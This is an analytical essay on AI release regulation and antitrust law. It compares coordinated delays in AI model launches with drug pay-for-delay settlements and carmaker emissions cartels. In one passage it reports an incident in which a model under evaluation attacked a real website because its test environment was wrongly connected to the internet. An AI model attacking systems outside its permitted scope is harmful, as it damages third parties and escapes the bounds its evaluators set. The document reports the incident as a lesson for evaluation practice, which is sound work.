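President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. The companies promised four layers of checks, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

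1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

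*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to AI Central, the 308-word accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. The signatories later agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might face an FTC case for deceiving customers, but the case would come too late to prevent a release.

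The third layer also has a gap. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose Alder's policy lets it sell a model that can break into one in ten company networks. An auditor could find that Alder measured this ability accurately and followed its policy, and the model would still go on sale. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no common testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may eventually agree on one.

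### Which rules can stop a release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test frontier models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei's five principles of November would extend the blocking power to training and internal use.

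The rules in force or about to take effect are weaker:

| Rule | Main duty before release | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general duty to test | No general power, but export controls can cut off access |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclose safety procedures and tests | No, on Amodei's description of it as a transparency law |
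| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, by order of the European Commission |

The US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls exist to keep technology from foreigners. They provide no regular safety test, and a developer cannot know in advance what requirements it must meet.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the Director of National Intelligence, has 120 days to recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. A law is further off, since overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, estimates that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Even if they all voted for a release law, an override would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11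 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress, have a better chance.

California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer that honestly reports a serious risk may still release the model. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law alongside its main safety policy, which suggests that what a company discloses for the state may differ from the policy it follows.

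The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and follows California's approach.

The EU AI Act goes furthest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

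The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission would have to act quickly to stop a launch. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must normally send the Commission a report on a new model before selling the model. Officials can then object, but the developer can go ahead if they don't. The Commission can also turn a developer's promise to reduce a risk into a legal obligation. For example, Alder could promise to withhold one dangerous feature until it had better safeguards, without involving Birch in the decision.

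### Tests that keep competitors out

A release test affects competition even when developers take it separately. aicentral argues that a company that helps set the passing score also influences when a rival's model can pass. The company could choose a score that its own next model will reach easily but a smaller rival's will not.

Costs can have the same effect. A $5 million review would take 0.05 per cent of Alder's $10 billion annual revenue, but 10 per cent of Cedar's $50 million. AI Central objects to the White House accord on these grounds, arguing that the signatories already have safety teams and board oversight, while smaller developers would have to build them if Congress turned the four layers into law. AI Central also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the leading developers' safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors.

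Open-weight models are harder to review fairly because their developers have no control over the copies. If a test required developers to monitor every user and switch off a dangerous model, no open-weight developer could pass. A fairer test would measure how much a model helps an attacker after someone has removed its safeguards. An open-weight model would then fail only because of a danger the reviewer had measured, so a weak model could pass, though a powerful one might not.

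The people who write the criteria should have no stake in which company passes, and they should publish the criteria well before the test. Small developers should be able to afford the test, and any developer that fails should receive reasons and a date for another attempt. Exempting models far below the frontier would also help, since these models add little risk and their makers are least able to pay. These safeguards would not make every exclusion lawful, but a rejected developer could see whether the reviewer had treated it like the others.

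### When rivals share an evaluator

Few organisations can test frontier models, so competitors often use the same ones. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a mistake that spread this way. OpenAI had hired the testing firm Irregular, and a model attacked a real website because a test environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet. Irregular later traced several customers' public disclosures to the same fault.

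A shared evaluator can also reveal one developer's commercial plans to another. Suppose Alder tells an evaluator that its new model will go on sale on 1 April. Birch then asks for a test in March and hears that the evaluator's cybersecurity team is busy with a large model until the 28th. Birch can guess which company is about to launch. It might bring its own release forward, which would be good for customers. But if Birch had planned to cut prices to win Alder's subscribers, it might wait to see what Alder charged.

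Alder and Birch may hire the same evaluator, but they can violate Section 1 if they exchange sensitive information through it and the exchange harms competition, even if they never agree on release dates. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court revived an employee's suit alleging that oil companies kept pay down by exchanging detailed salary data with a consultant's help.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR reduces the risk of confidential information leaking. METR's embedded team works separately, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic also withholds the design of its models because the evaluators may work for other companies. The drawback is that a model's design can matter to its safety. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough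 reason.

Launch plans need similar protection. Alder could give the evaluator a testing window of several weeks instead of a release date, and never mention prices. A separate scheduling office could assign test dates without telling one customer about another. The evaluator should publish any comparisons between companies only after the models are on sale. Staff who have worked inside Alder should wait some months before moving to Birch.

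Investigators may also be interested in evaluators' records. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to demand evidence from METR, as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI, in its inquiry into recent incidents. Evaluators therefore have a reason of their own to avoid collecting launch plans they do not need.

### Compulsion and encouragement

Alder and Birch are safe from antitrust liability for holding back their models if a federal law requires them to do so. Congress can also expressly exempt an agreement from antitrust law, but an official's approval offers much less protection.

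In 1935 and 1936, large oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners in the Midwest to keep it from pushing down prices. They later argued that federal officials had known about and approved the purchases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the US Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given the companies immunity from antitrust law. Congress had earlier created a procedure for approving such plans, and the companies had not used it.

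States can protect companies from federal antitrust law under a doctrine called state-action immunity. The Supreme Court set two conditions in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980): the state must clearly express a policy of restricting competition and actively supervise the private companies involved. California had required wine merchants to follow prices that producers filed with the state. The policy was clear, but officials never reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, so the scheme failed the second condition.

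Supervision is especially important when competitors make the decisions. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, had told non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity without active supervision by the state. A state board on which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employees decided which models could go on sale would have the same problem. State officials would need to examine its decisions properly and have the power to change or reject them.

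EU law makes a similar distinction. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice held that Article 101 does not apply when national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. Companies remain responsible if a government only encourages the conduct or makes it easier.

The internal controls and audits in the White House accord do not limit supply, so they carry little antitrust risk in themselves. The regular meetings on standards are riskier, because competitors that discuss how long testing should take can easily move on to when each will release its next model. If they agreed on a release date there, Trump's signature would not protect them from antitrust law, because the accord is only government encouragement.

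An official may also privately ask companies to delay a release. If the White House asks two competing developers, Alder and Birch, to wait a month, each can decide for itself. But if Alder then calls Birch to make sure both will wait, a court could treat their understanding as an agreement between competitors, even though the White House suggested the delay.

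## Drug patent settlements that set an entry date

Makers of generics, which are cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, often settle patent disputes by promising to stay off the market until a set date. These delayed-entry agreements closely resemble the clause under which Alder and Birch hold back their models until June. Courts accept many of these settlements, so they are a tempting precedent for AI developers.

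### Why the two sides settle

American law encourages generic makers to challenge patents. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic maker can get its copy approved without repeating the brand-name company's expensive tests. It can apply before the patents expire by declaring that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. The patent holder usually sues, and if it does so within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to withhold approval for 30 months or until a court decides the case. The first generic maker to file such a challenge can earn 180 days on the market without competition from other generic applicants, which may be worth several hundred million dollars.

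If a drug patent dispute goes to court, the patent holder could lose its monopoly years early, and the generic maker could spend about $10 million on the lawsuit and have nothing to sell. They can instead settle by agreeing on a date before the patent expires. The patent holder licenses the generic maker to sell the drug from that date, and the generic maker drops its challenge.

Suppose that a patent has 10 years left and an even chance of surviving in court. The patent holder earns 100 a year while it sells alone. Once the generic arrives, lower prices cut the two companies' combined profit to 60 a year, of which the patent holder earns 40 and the generic maker 20. The table compares their profits over the 10 years, leaving out legal costs:

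| | Patent holder | Generic maker | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to court (average result)** | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| **Generic enters after 5 years, no payment** | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| **Generic enters after 8 years and receives 100** | 780 | 140 | 920 |

If a drug patent has ten years left and an even chance of surviving a trial, a settlement that lets the competitor enter after five years gives each company what it could expect from the trial, without the cost and uncertainty. Buyers also get what they could expect, because they get five certain years of competition instead of an even chance of ten. If the patent had an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the equivalent entry date would be year 8.

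If the settlement includes a payment, the entry date no longer has to reflect the strength of the patent. With entry after eight years, the companies share an extra 120, which comes from buyers who pay the monopoly price for three more years. Any payment between 60 and 180 makes both companies better off than a trial would. These deals are called pay-for-delay agreements, and the payments are called reverse payments because the company that brought the lawsuit pays the company it sued.

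### The AndroGel settlement

The leading American case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Solvay obtained a patent in 2003, and later that year Actavis, then called Watson, applied to sell a generic version. Paddock then applied too, and another company, Par, shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of any profits. Solvay sued Actavis and Paddock.

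The FDA approved the Actavis product, but in 2006 the companies settled. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the other generic makers made roughly similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock $12 million, Par $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. These payments total $243 million to $342 million.

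The companies described this money as payment for services, such as Actavis promoting AndroGel to urologists. The FTC claimed that the services were worth little and that Solvay was really paying its rivals not to compete.

An appeals court dismissed the FTC's case. It reasoned that a valid patent would have let Solvay keep generics out until the patent expired, so a settlement that let them in earlier could not violate antitrust law. The Supreme Court reversed 5–3. The majority refused to judge the agreement only by what a valid patent would allow, because Solvay's patent might have been invalid or the generics might not have infringed it, and the settlement ended the lawsuit that would have decided both points.

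The Court held that a large payment without a good explanation can violate antitrust law, but it did not presume such payments unlawful. The FTC had to prove its case under the rule of reason. A judge would consider how large the payment was compared with the legal costs the patent holder expected to save, whether it was a fair price for real services, and whether the companies had another convincing justification.

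The appeals court had worried that an antitrust case would turn into a second patent trial. The majority thought judges could usually avoid this, because the size of an unexplained payment can be a "workable surrogate" for the weakness of the patent. In the example above, a patent holder that pays 100 for entry in year 8 keeps 780. It would expect more than 780 from a trial if it thought its chance of winning was above 63 per cent. Its willingness to pay therefore suggests that it thought its chance was lower.

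Companies can still settle without a payment. The majority mentioned agreements that let the generic enter before the patent expires, and accepted that these bring competition sooner. The FTC's case later settled without a final ruling that the defendants' payments were lawful.

### The dissent

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two other justices, agreed with the appeals court. Because a patent is a lawful monopoly, he saw no antitrust violation if a settlement gave Solvay nothing beyond what its patent already allowed. He thought any question about whether the patent was valid should be decided under patent law.

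Roberts also doubted that a large payment proves a weak patent. A patent holder may be 95 per cent sure of winning and still pay a great deal to remove the remaining risk. In the example, a trial would be worth an average of 970 to such a company, compared with 1,000 if it kept the generic out for all 10 years. Based on expected profits alone, it should pay no more than 30, but a cautious company might pay more. This is a fair criticism of treating the payment as proof, but a weaker reason to dismiss a case before the patent holder has had to explain what it was paying for.

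He also objected that even a settlement with early entry and no payment removes the chance that a court will strike down the patent. That is true, but buyers get guaranteed years of competition in exchange. When the patent holder pays for a later entry date, buyers lose some of those years and the companies share the extra profit.

Finally, Roberts predicted that the ruling would discourage settlements, and therefore patent challenges, because generic makers would have less to gain. He cited a study in which generic makers won 82 cases and lost 89 over a decade, so a challenge was roughly as risky as in the example. But companies kept settling. The FTC counted a then-record 232 settlements in fiscal year 2016, and hardly any included a payment much larger than the legal costs saved.

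### How much delay the payments bought

A 2003 law requires drug companies to send certain patent settlements to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department within ten days. The FTC staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) used these filings to examine payments made before *Actavis*. Companies filed 218 final settlements between fiscal years 2004 and 2009. In 66 of them, the generic maker accepted a delay and received some form of compensation.

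The staff measured the time from signing to generic entry, giving more weight to drugs with higher sales. When a drug had several settlements, they counted only the one with the earliest entry date. Settlements with compensation delayed entry nearly 17 months longer than those without it. For someone paying $300 a month for a drug whose generic would cost $30 a month, a 17-month delay would cost an extra $4,590.

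They then estimated the annual cost to buyers:

1. About $90 billion of yearly brand-name sales faced a patent challenge.
2. Roughly 15 per cent of the drugs would settle each year, and 24 per cent of those settlements would include a payment and a delay. That left about $3.2 billion of sales.
3. Generics would eventually take 90 per cent of prescriptions at prices 85 per cent lower, which would save buyers about 77 per cent.
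4. Multiplying $3.2 billion by 77 per cent and by 1.42 years of delay gives $3.5 billion.

The staff's estimates ranged widely, from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion a year, depending on the assumptions. The 17-month figure is a difference between averages and isn't adjusted for how long each patent had left. If companies were more likely to pay when a patent had many years to run, some of the extra delay would have happened even without the payments.

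The law firm Jones Day's *FTC Staff Report Criticizes Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements* (2010) called the study "a political document more than a helpful guideline". The FTC was campaigning for a law against these payments, and it published no detailed model that outsiders could check. But the study shows that payments were unnecessary in most cases, because 152 of the 218 settlements did not combine compensation with a delay.

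The number of these deals kept rising for a while, from 19 in fiscal year 2009 to 31 in 2010, according to PharmTech's *FTC Finds 60% Increase in Pay-to-Delay Deals*. In a separate statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that restricting them would reduce the federal debt by almost $5 billion. This is much less than the $35 billion FTC staff expected buyers to save over ten years, partly because the government pays for only some of the country's drugs.

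Patent holders could also compensate generic makers without paying them cash. A patent holder can sell its own unbranded version of a drug, which competes with the first generic during that generic's 180 days of exclusivity. In about a quarter of settlements with first challengers between fiscal years 2004 and 2008, the patent holder promised not to sell one, and the generic maker accepted a later entry date. The promise was worth money to the generic maker because it faced less competition after it entered.

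Paying the first challenger to delay could also keep other generics off the market, because they had to wait until the first had been on sale for 180 days. Of the 66 settlements with compensation, 51 were with first challengers.

### Humira's staggered licences

AbbVie's settlements over Humira, a treatment for arthritis and several other diseases, are an example of lawful settlements with many rivals. AbbVie's main American patent on the drug expired at the end of 2016, but the company had obtained 132 more, the last of which runs until 2034. Several companies wanted to sell biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made from living cells. AbbVie sued for patent infringement, and each company settled for a licence with a set start date, ranging from January to December 2023.

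Health plans that had paid for Humira claimed that AbbVie and its rivals had divided the market. In *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc* (2022), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal of their suit. AbbVie had paid none of these rivals to wait, and it had given up its claim to exclude them for the remaining years. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Claims Brought Against AbbVie*, this was the first appellate ruling to apply *Actavis* to biosimilars.

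The health plans had a more subtle argument about Europe, where AbbVie let biosimilars enter in October 2018. They said that AbbVie had given its rivals more than four years of European profits in exchange for a later start in the United States. The court rejected this for three main reasons:

- Three of the companies apparently had no plans to sell in Europe, yet they accepted 2023 dates in the United States.
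- AbbVie could not have kept biosimilars out of Europe completely, because by its own account its patents there covered only three of Humira's nine approved uses after 2018.
- *Actavis* had distinguished a payment from money that a company gives up when it compromises on a claim.

Critics thought the court had gone too far. A column in Competition Policy International (2022) described the ruling as a return to the law before *Actavis*, when judges looked only at what a patent allowed. The criticism has some merit, since a company can reward a rival without sending it money. But the entry dates don't suggest that rivals were rewarded for waiting. They fell roughly a third of the way between the expiry of the main patent and that of the last one, which in the earlier example would match a patent with a one-in-three chance of surviving.

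### The European cases

European courts treat payments for delay more harshly than US courts do under *Actavis*. The European Commission's main early case was against the Danish company Lundbeck, whose basic patents on the antidepressant citalopram had expired. Lundbeck still had patents on some ways of making the drug. It paid generic makers to stay out of the market and bought generic stock to destroy it. The Commission fined Lundbeck €93.8 million in 2013, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2021.

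A court can condemn such a deal only if it finds that the companies were at least potential competitors. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) explained how to decide this in a case about another antidepressant, paroxetine. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had a patent on a way of making the drug and had paid two generic makers to delay entering the market. McDermott Will & Emery, a law firm, reports that the British competition authority fined GSK about £37.6 million.

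The judges asked whether each generic maker had a firm intention and the ability to enter the market, and whether it faced an insurmountable barrier. Evidence could include an application for marketing approval, a stock of the drug or a legal challenge to the patent. The judges did not regard a disputed patent as an insurmountable barrier. They treated a genuine patent dispute as evidence that the companies were potential competitors, and a large payment as even stronger evidence.

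In the same judgment, *Generics v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), the court ruled that a settlement restricts competition by its object if the only explanation for what the generic maker receives is that both companies would rather not compete. Mondaq's *CJEU, judgment dated January 30, 2020* adds that this does not apply if the companies prove that the agreement promoted competition.

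The Servier cases extended this approach to licences. Servier made perindopril, a heart drug, and settled with several challengers after the patent on the active ingredient expired. The Commission fined Servier more than €330 million and the generic makers about €97 million. One of the generic makers, Krka, had received a licence to sell in seven central and eastern European countries and had agreed to stay out of most others.

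Financier Worldwide's *Recent judgments from the EU’s top court narrow the scope* (2024) explains that a lower court had thought the Krka settlement good for competition. The Court of Justice disagreed. Its press release, *The Court of Justice rules on the existence of agreements* (2024), reports that it upheld the Commission's findings on two of the three agreements between Servier and Krka and sent the third back to the lower court.

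Krka's bargain resembles the one the health plans alleged over Humira. In both, a rival supposedly got into some countries in return for staying out of others. The European judges accepted this theory and the Seventh Circuit did not, though the facts also differed because some of AbbVie's rivals received nothing in Europe. Still, AI developers that operate in both the United States and the European Union could not assume that EU courts would accept a bargain because a US court had.

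The latest major European judgment came on 23 October 2025 and concerned Cephalon's sleep-disorder drug, modafinil. In a 2005 settlement, Teva promised not to compete with Cephalon or challenge its patents, according to the General Court of the European Union. Cephalon also made several business deals with Teva. Slaughter and May's *European Court of Justice upholds European Commission fine for Teva and Cephalon* reports that the Court of Justice found no explanation for what Teva received except the companies' interest in not competing, and upheld fines of €60.5 million. Macfarlanes' *Wake up call* warns companies about such side deals. A company may have a good reason to buy supplies from a rival, but it should be able to show that it would have bought them at the same price without the settlement.

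In the United States, Teva settled the FTC's case over the same drug in 2015. According to Baker McKenzie, it agreed not to make similar business deals within 30 days of a settlement that delays a generic. It could still accept up to $7 million for legal costs that a settlement saved. In 2019, California passed a law that presumes many payments for delay are unlawful, and generic makers challenged the law in court. In 2025, US senators again introduced a bill to create a similar presumption nationally.

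### A release agreement has no patent behind it

Some delay in a patent settlement may be lawful because the patent holder might have kept its rival out anyway. In the example, the patent would have given its holder an average of five years without competition, so only delay beyond year 5 counted as extra.

Alder has no comparable right against a model that Birch built itself, so it cannot lawfully delay Birch's release at all. If the two developers would together earn 100 a year before that release and 60 a year after it, as in the drug example, a promise by Birch to wait two years would earn them 80 more in total, and buyers would lose at least that much.

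*Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), which the Supreme Court cited in *Actavis*, is a closer precedent. Two companies sold courses for the Georgia bar exam. One agreed to leave the state and let the other use its name and materials there, and the other agreed not to compete with it elsewhere. The company that left received $100 for each student and a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The agreement did not settle a patent dispute, and the Court held it "unlawful on its face".

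Without a patent, a release agreement is also harder to enforce. If a generic maker starts selling before its licence begins, the patent holder can sue for infringement and ask a court to stop the sales. If Birch releases its model early, Alder can rely only on their contract, which a court is unlikely to enforce.

A real dispute over copying would be different. Suppose Alder accuses Cedar of stealing training methods that would have saved Cedar eight months of work. If Alder has an even chance of proving this, a four-month delay to Cedar's model would roughly match what each side could expect from a trial. The delay should cover only the disputed model, and Alder should not pay Cedar to accept a longer delay. Such a settlement could be lawful for the same reason as an ordinary patent settlement, but it would not justify delaying Birch, which copied nothing.

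### Payments and staggered dates

A developer that is ready to release first loses the most from a common delay and might ask to be paid for waiting. Suppose that a three-month wait would cost Alder $300 million in profit and that Birch, whose model is not ready, would gain $200 million from less competition. If Birch offered Alder $150 million, a court would see a rival sharing its gains from the delay, much as Solvay allegedly did. The payment also would not make Alder's model safer.

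Reimbursing Alder for outside testing is easier to explain, especially if the payment stays close to the tester's invoices. The $7 million limit in Teva's settlement similarly separated saved costs from a share of the profits. But a fair price for testing would not make a separate promise to withhold the model lawful.

Developers could also compensate each other without money. If Alder and Birch both wait until June, each benefits from the other's delay. American courts might disagree about whether that counts as a payment, but without a patent the answer would matter little, because the promises to wait themselves restrain competition.

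Staggered release dates, like the entry dates for Humira's rivals, could improve safety. If Alder released in April, Birch in July and Cedar in October, defenders would have three months to deal with each new model before the next. But Alder would also have three months without new competition from Birch, and the companies would have divided the calendar much as others divide territory. AbbVie could offer different dates because each rival needed a licence under its patents, but AI developers have no such reason to agree on an order. Separate safety reviews could produce some of the same spacing without an agreement.

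### Clauses that advance entry

A generic maker that agrees to wait risks another company winning in court and entering first. Many settlements therefore allow it to enter earlier if another generic does. Actavis could sell its version of AndroGel before August 2015 if someone else marketed a generic sooner. Teva's licence for modafinil was to begin in October 2012, or earlier if another generic entered, according to Mondaq's *Pay for delay continued*.

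These clauses can help buyers, because several generics may arrive at once. They can also discourage the patent challenges that would trigger them. Suppose a second generic maker has an even chance of winning a lawsuit that costs 10. If winning would make it the only generic for two years, earning 20 a year, the lawsuit is worth 20 on average and the company will sue. If winning immediately lets in the company that settled, and each earns 8 a year over those two years, the lawsuit is worth only 8 on average and the company will not sue.

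Judges have disagreed about whether such a clause can itself count as compensation. In 2015 a federal judge in New York rejected the theory that it can, in a case about the diabetes drug Actos. In 2020 a judge in California let buyers of HIV drugs pursue a claim against Gilead and Teva that relied partly on these clauses. A jury later found that the companies' settlement did not include a payment for delay, as the Pink Sheet's *Pay-For-Delay Deals May Be Smaller After Supreme Court Okays FTC Suits* notes.

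An agreement between AI developers could include a similar clause:

> Each company may release its model on 1 June 2027, or as soon as any other company puts on general sale a model that scores at least 80 per cent on the test in Schedule C.

This clause would make Alder and Birch more willing to wait, because they would not have to hold back until June while Cedar took their customers. It would also limit the harm to buyers, since the delay would end once a comparable model was on sale. But Cedar would know that two more models would follow its own almost at once, so it might release later, even though it had never joined the agreement.

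The trigger would also be harder to define than in a drug licence. The FDA decides whether a generic is equivalent to the original, and pharmacists can substitute one for the other. Cedar's model, by contrast, might match Alder's at writing software but be much worse at finding security flaws. Alder and Birch would need to choose a test that measured the danger that worried them, and an outsider would have to run it on Cedar's model.

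Even a well-chosen test would leave a gap in the safety case for the agreement. A drug company can safely bring its date forward when a second generic enters, because the second drug does not make the first more dangerous. But if Alder was waiting to fix faults in its model, the clause would let it sell the model after Cedar's release, before it had finished fixing them.

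## Carmakers' agreements on emissions technology

Drug settlements mostly affect the people who pay for the drugs, but car exhaust also harms people who never bought the car, much as a dangerous AI model could harm people who never use it. Competition authorities have investigated carmakers over pollution technology several times. American companies allegedly agreed in the 1950s and 1960s to install pollution controls later than they could have, and German companies agreed in 2009 not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2019, by contrast, authorities investigated four carmakers that had promised California their cars would pollute less than the federal government planned to allow.

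### The American smog case

In July 1955, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. This arrangement, called a cross-licence, lets every company use a good device as soon as one of them invents it, but it also weakens the incentive to invent. Suppose a device costs $10 million to develop and would earn its inventor $25 million if rivals had to do without it for a few years. If rivals can use it at once for free, the inventor might earn only $6 million, $4 million less than it spent.

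The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. But in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It accused them of conspiring to end competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders.

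Fifteen states made more detailed allegations the following year in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They claimed that the carmakers had agreed to limit publicity about their research and to evaluate outsiders' patents together. If one company licensed such a patent, the others were to get equally good terms. The states also alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install new devices only on a common date. This resembles the clause under which Alder and Birch hold back their models until June.

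The states' main example was a device that burns fumes that would otherwise escape the engine. They said that the carmakers could have installed it nationwide in their 1962 models, and some were willing to, but that in 1961 they all agreed to wait until the 1963 models outside California. The carmakers then allegedly delayed an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require. American factories made 8.6 million cars in 1966, so a one-year delay could leave millions of dirtier cars on the road.

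A common date can also keep regulators from learning what is possible, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a device is ready until a company installs it. If one company installs it early, regulators can see that it works and require it of everyone.

### A settlement without a trial

No court decided whether these allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated the carmakers for 18 months before the lawsuit without charging anyone with a crime. In October 1969 the carmakers settled with the Justice Department, without admitting wrongdoing, through a consent decree, which is a court order whose terms both sides accept.

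Several states and cities objected to the settlement because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission, to support their own claims for treble damages. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to let them join the case, reasoning that they would delay it and that the carmakers would not have settled if they had to admit liability. But the judge preserved the grand jury's evidence for plaintiffs who could show good cause to see it. Under federal law, private plaintiffs can use a government victory at trial as initial proof of a violation, but not a consent decree. If the government settled a case against AI developers on similar terms, subscribers suing the developers would still have to prove that an agreement existed.

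The decree prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the decree with a looser *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which expired after five years. The new judgment barred agreements to delay installation or to restrict a company's choice of installation date, but it allowed joint research. It also allowed joint statements to regulators, as long as the companies did not agree to withhold individual ones.

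The 1982 version also requires the carmakers to license the older shared patents for free to anyone who asks. This remedy is sensible because it keeps the benefit of sharing and extends it to companies outside the original group.

The 15 states had asked for much more: a court order making the carmakers spend more on research until they had a fully effective device or a pollution-free engine. In 1972 the Supreme Court declined to hear the states' case itself and left it to a lower court. In the private lawsuits, the carmakers argued that a judge could only forbid the conduct, which the decree had already stopped. The judge noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the wording of the statute also covers losses that a violation still threatens to cause. A similar request would be awkward in an AI case, because the judge would have to order a developer to build a more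 capable model sooner.

### Diesel tanks and refills

The German carmakers' agreement concerned how well their emissions technology worked. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A car can remove them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres, which for most carmakers meant 8 to 10 litres. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, explains that this implied average use of 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. The agreement therefore also roughly settled how much fluid each car would use. A car using 2 litres per 1,000 kilometres would have emptied a 10-litre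 tank after only 5,000 kilometres. The companies also signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the legal standards.

The Commission found that the carmakers had the technology to reduce emissions further and had agreed not to compete on using it. Its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that consumers had missed the chance to buy less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

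The carmakers never carried out the plan as agreed. Volkswagen said its tanks and ranges were two to three times as large as those the companies had discussed, WhichCar reports. BMW put two tanks in most of its vehicles, according to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*. The Commission accepted that the real tanks were much larger than planned. It dated the end of the infringement to 1 October 2014, when the companies confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size.

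The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as a restriction of competition by object. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that such an agreement is unlawful even if nobody implements it. The carmakers had still reduced each other's uncertainty about whether a rival would clean its exhaust better. AI developers in Europe therefore could not defend a joint limit on technical progress simply by showing that they had kept releasing better models.

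The carmakers had legitimate reasons to prefer small tanks. A smaller tank makes a car lighter, which saves fuel and reduces carbon dioxide emissions, and it leaves more room for other parts. But each company could have weighed those advantages on its own.

The Commission did not decide whether the cars met emissions standards, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal devices that some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests. It dropped a related accusation about filters for petrol cars because the evidence was too weak.

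### The fine and Daimler's immunity

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million. It started with each company's European sales in 2013 of diesel cars that used the technology. For a company with €100 million in such sales, the calculation would run like this:

1. The Commission takes 16 per cent of the sales and multiplies it by the 5.27 years that the infringement lasted, which gives €84.3 million.
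2. It adds another 16 per cent of one year's sales as a deterrent, for a total of €100.3 million.
3. It takes off 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. That leaves €80.3 million.
4. It takes off 10 per cent because the company settled, which leaves €72.2 million.

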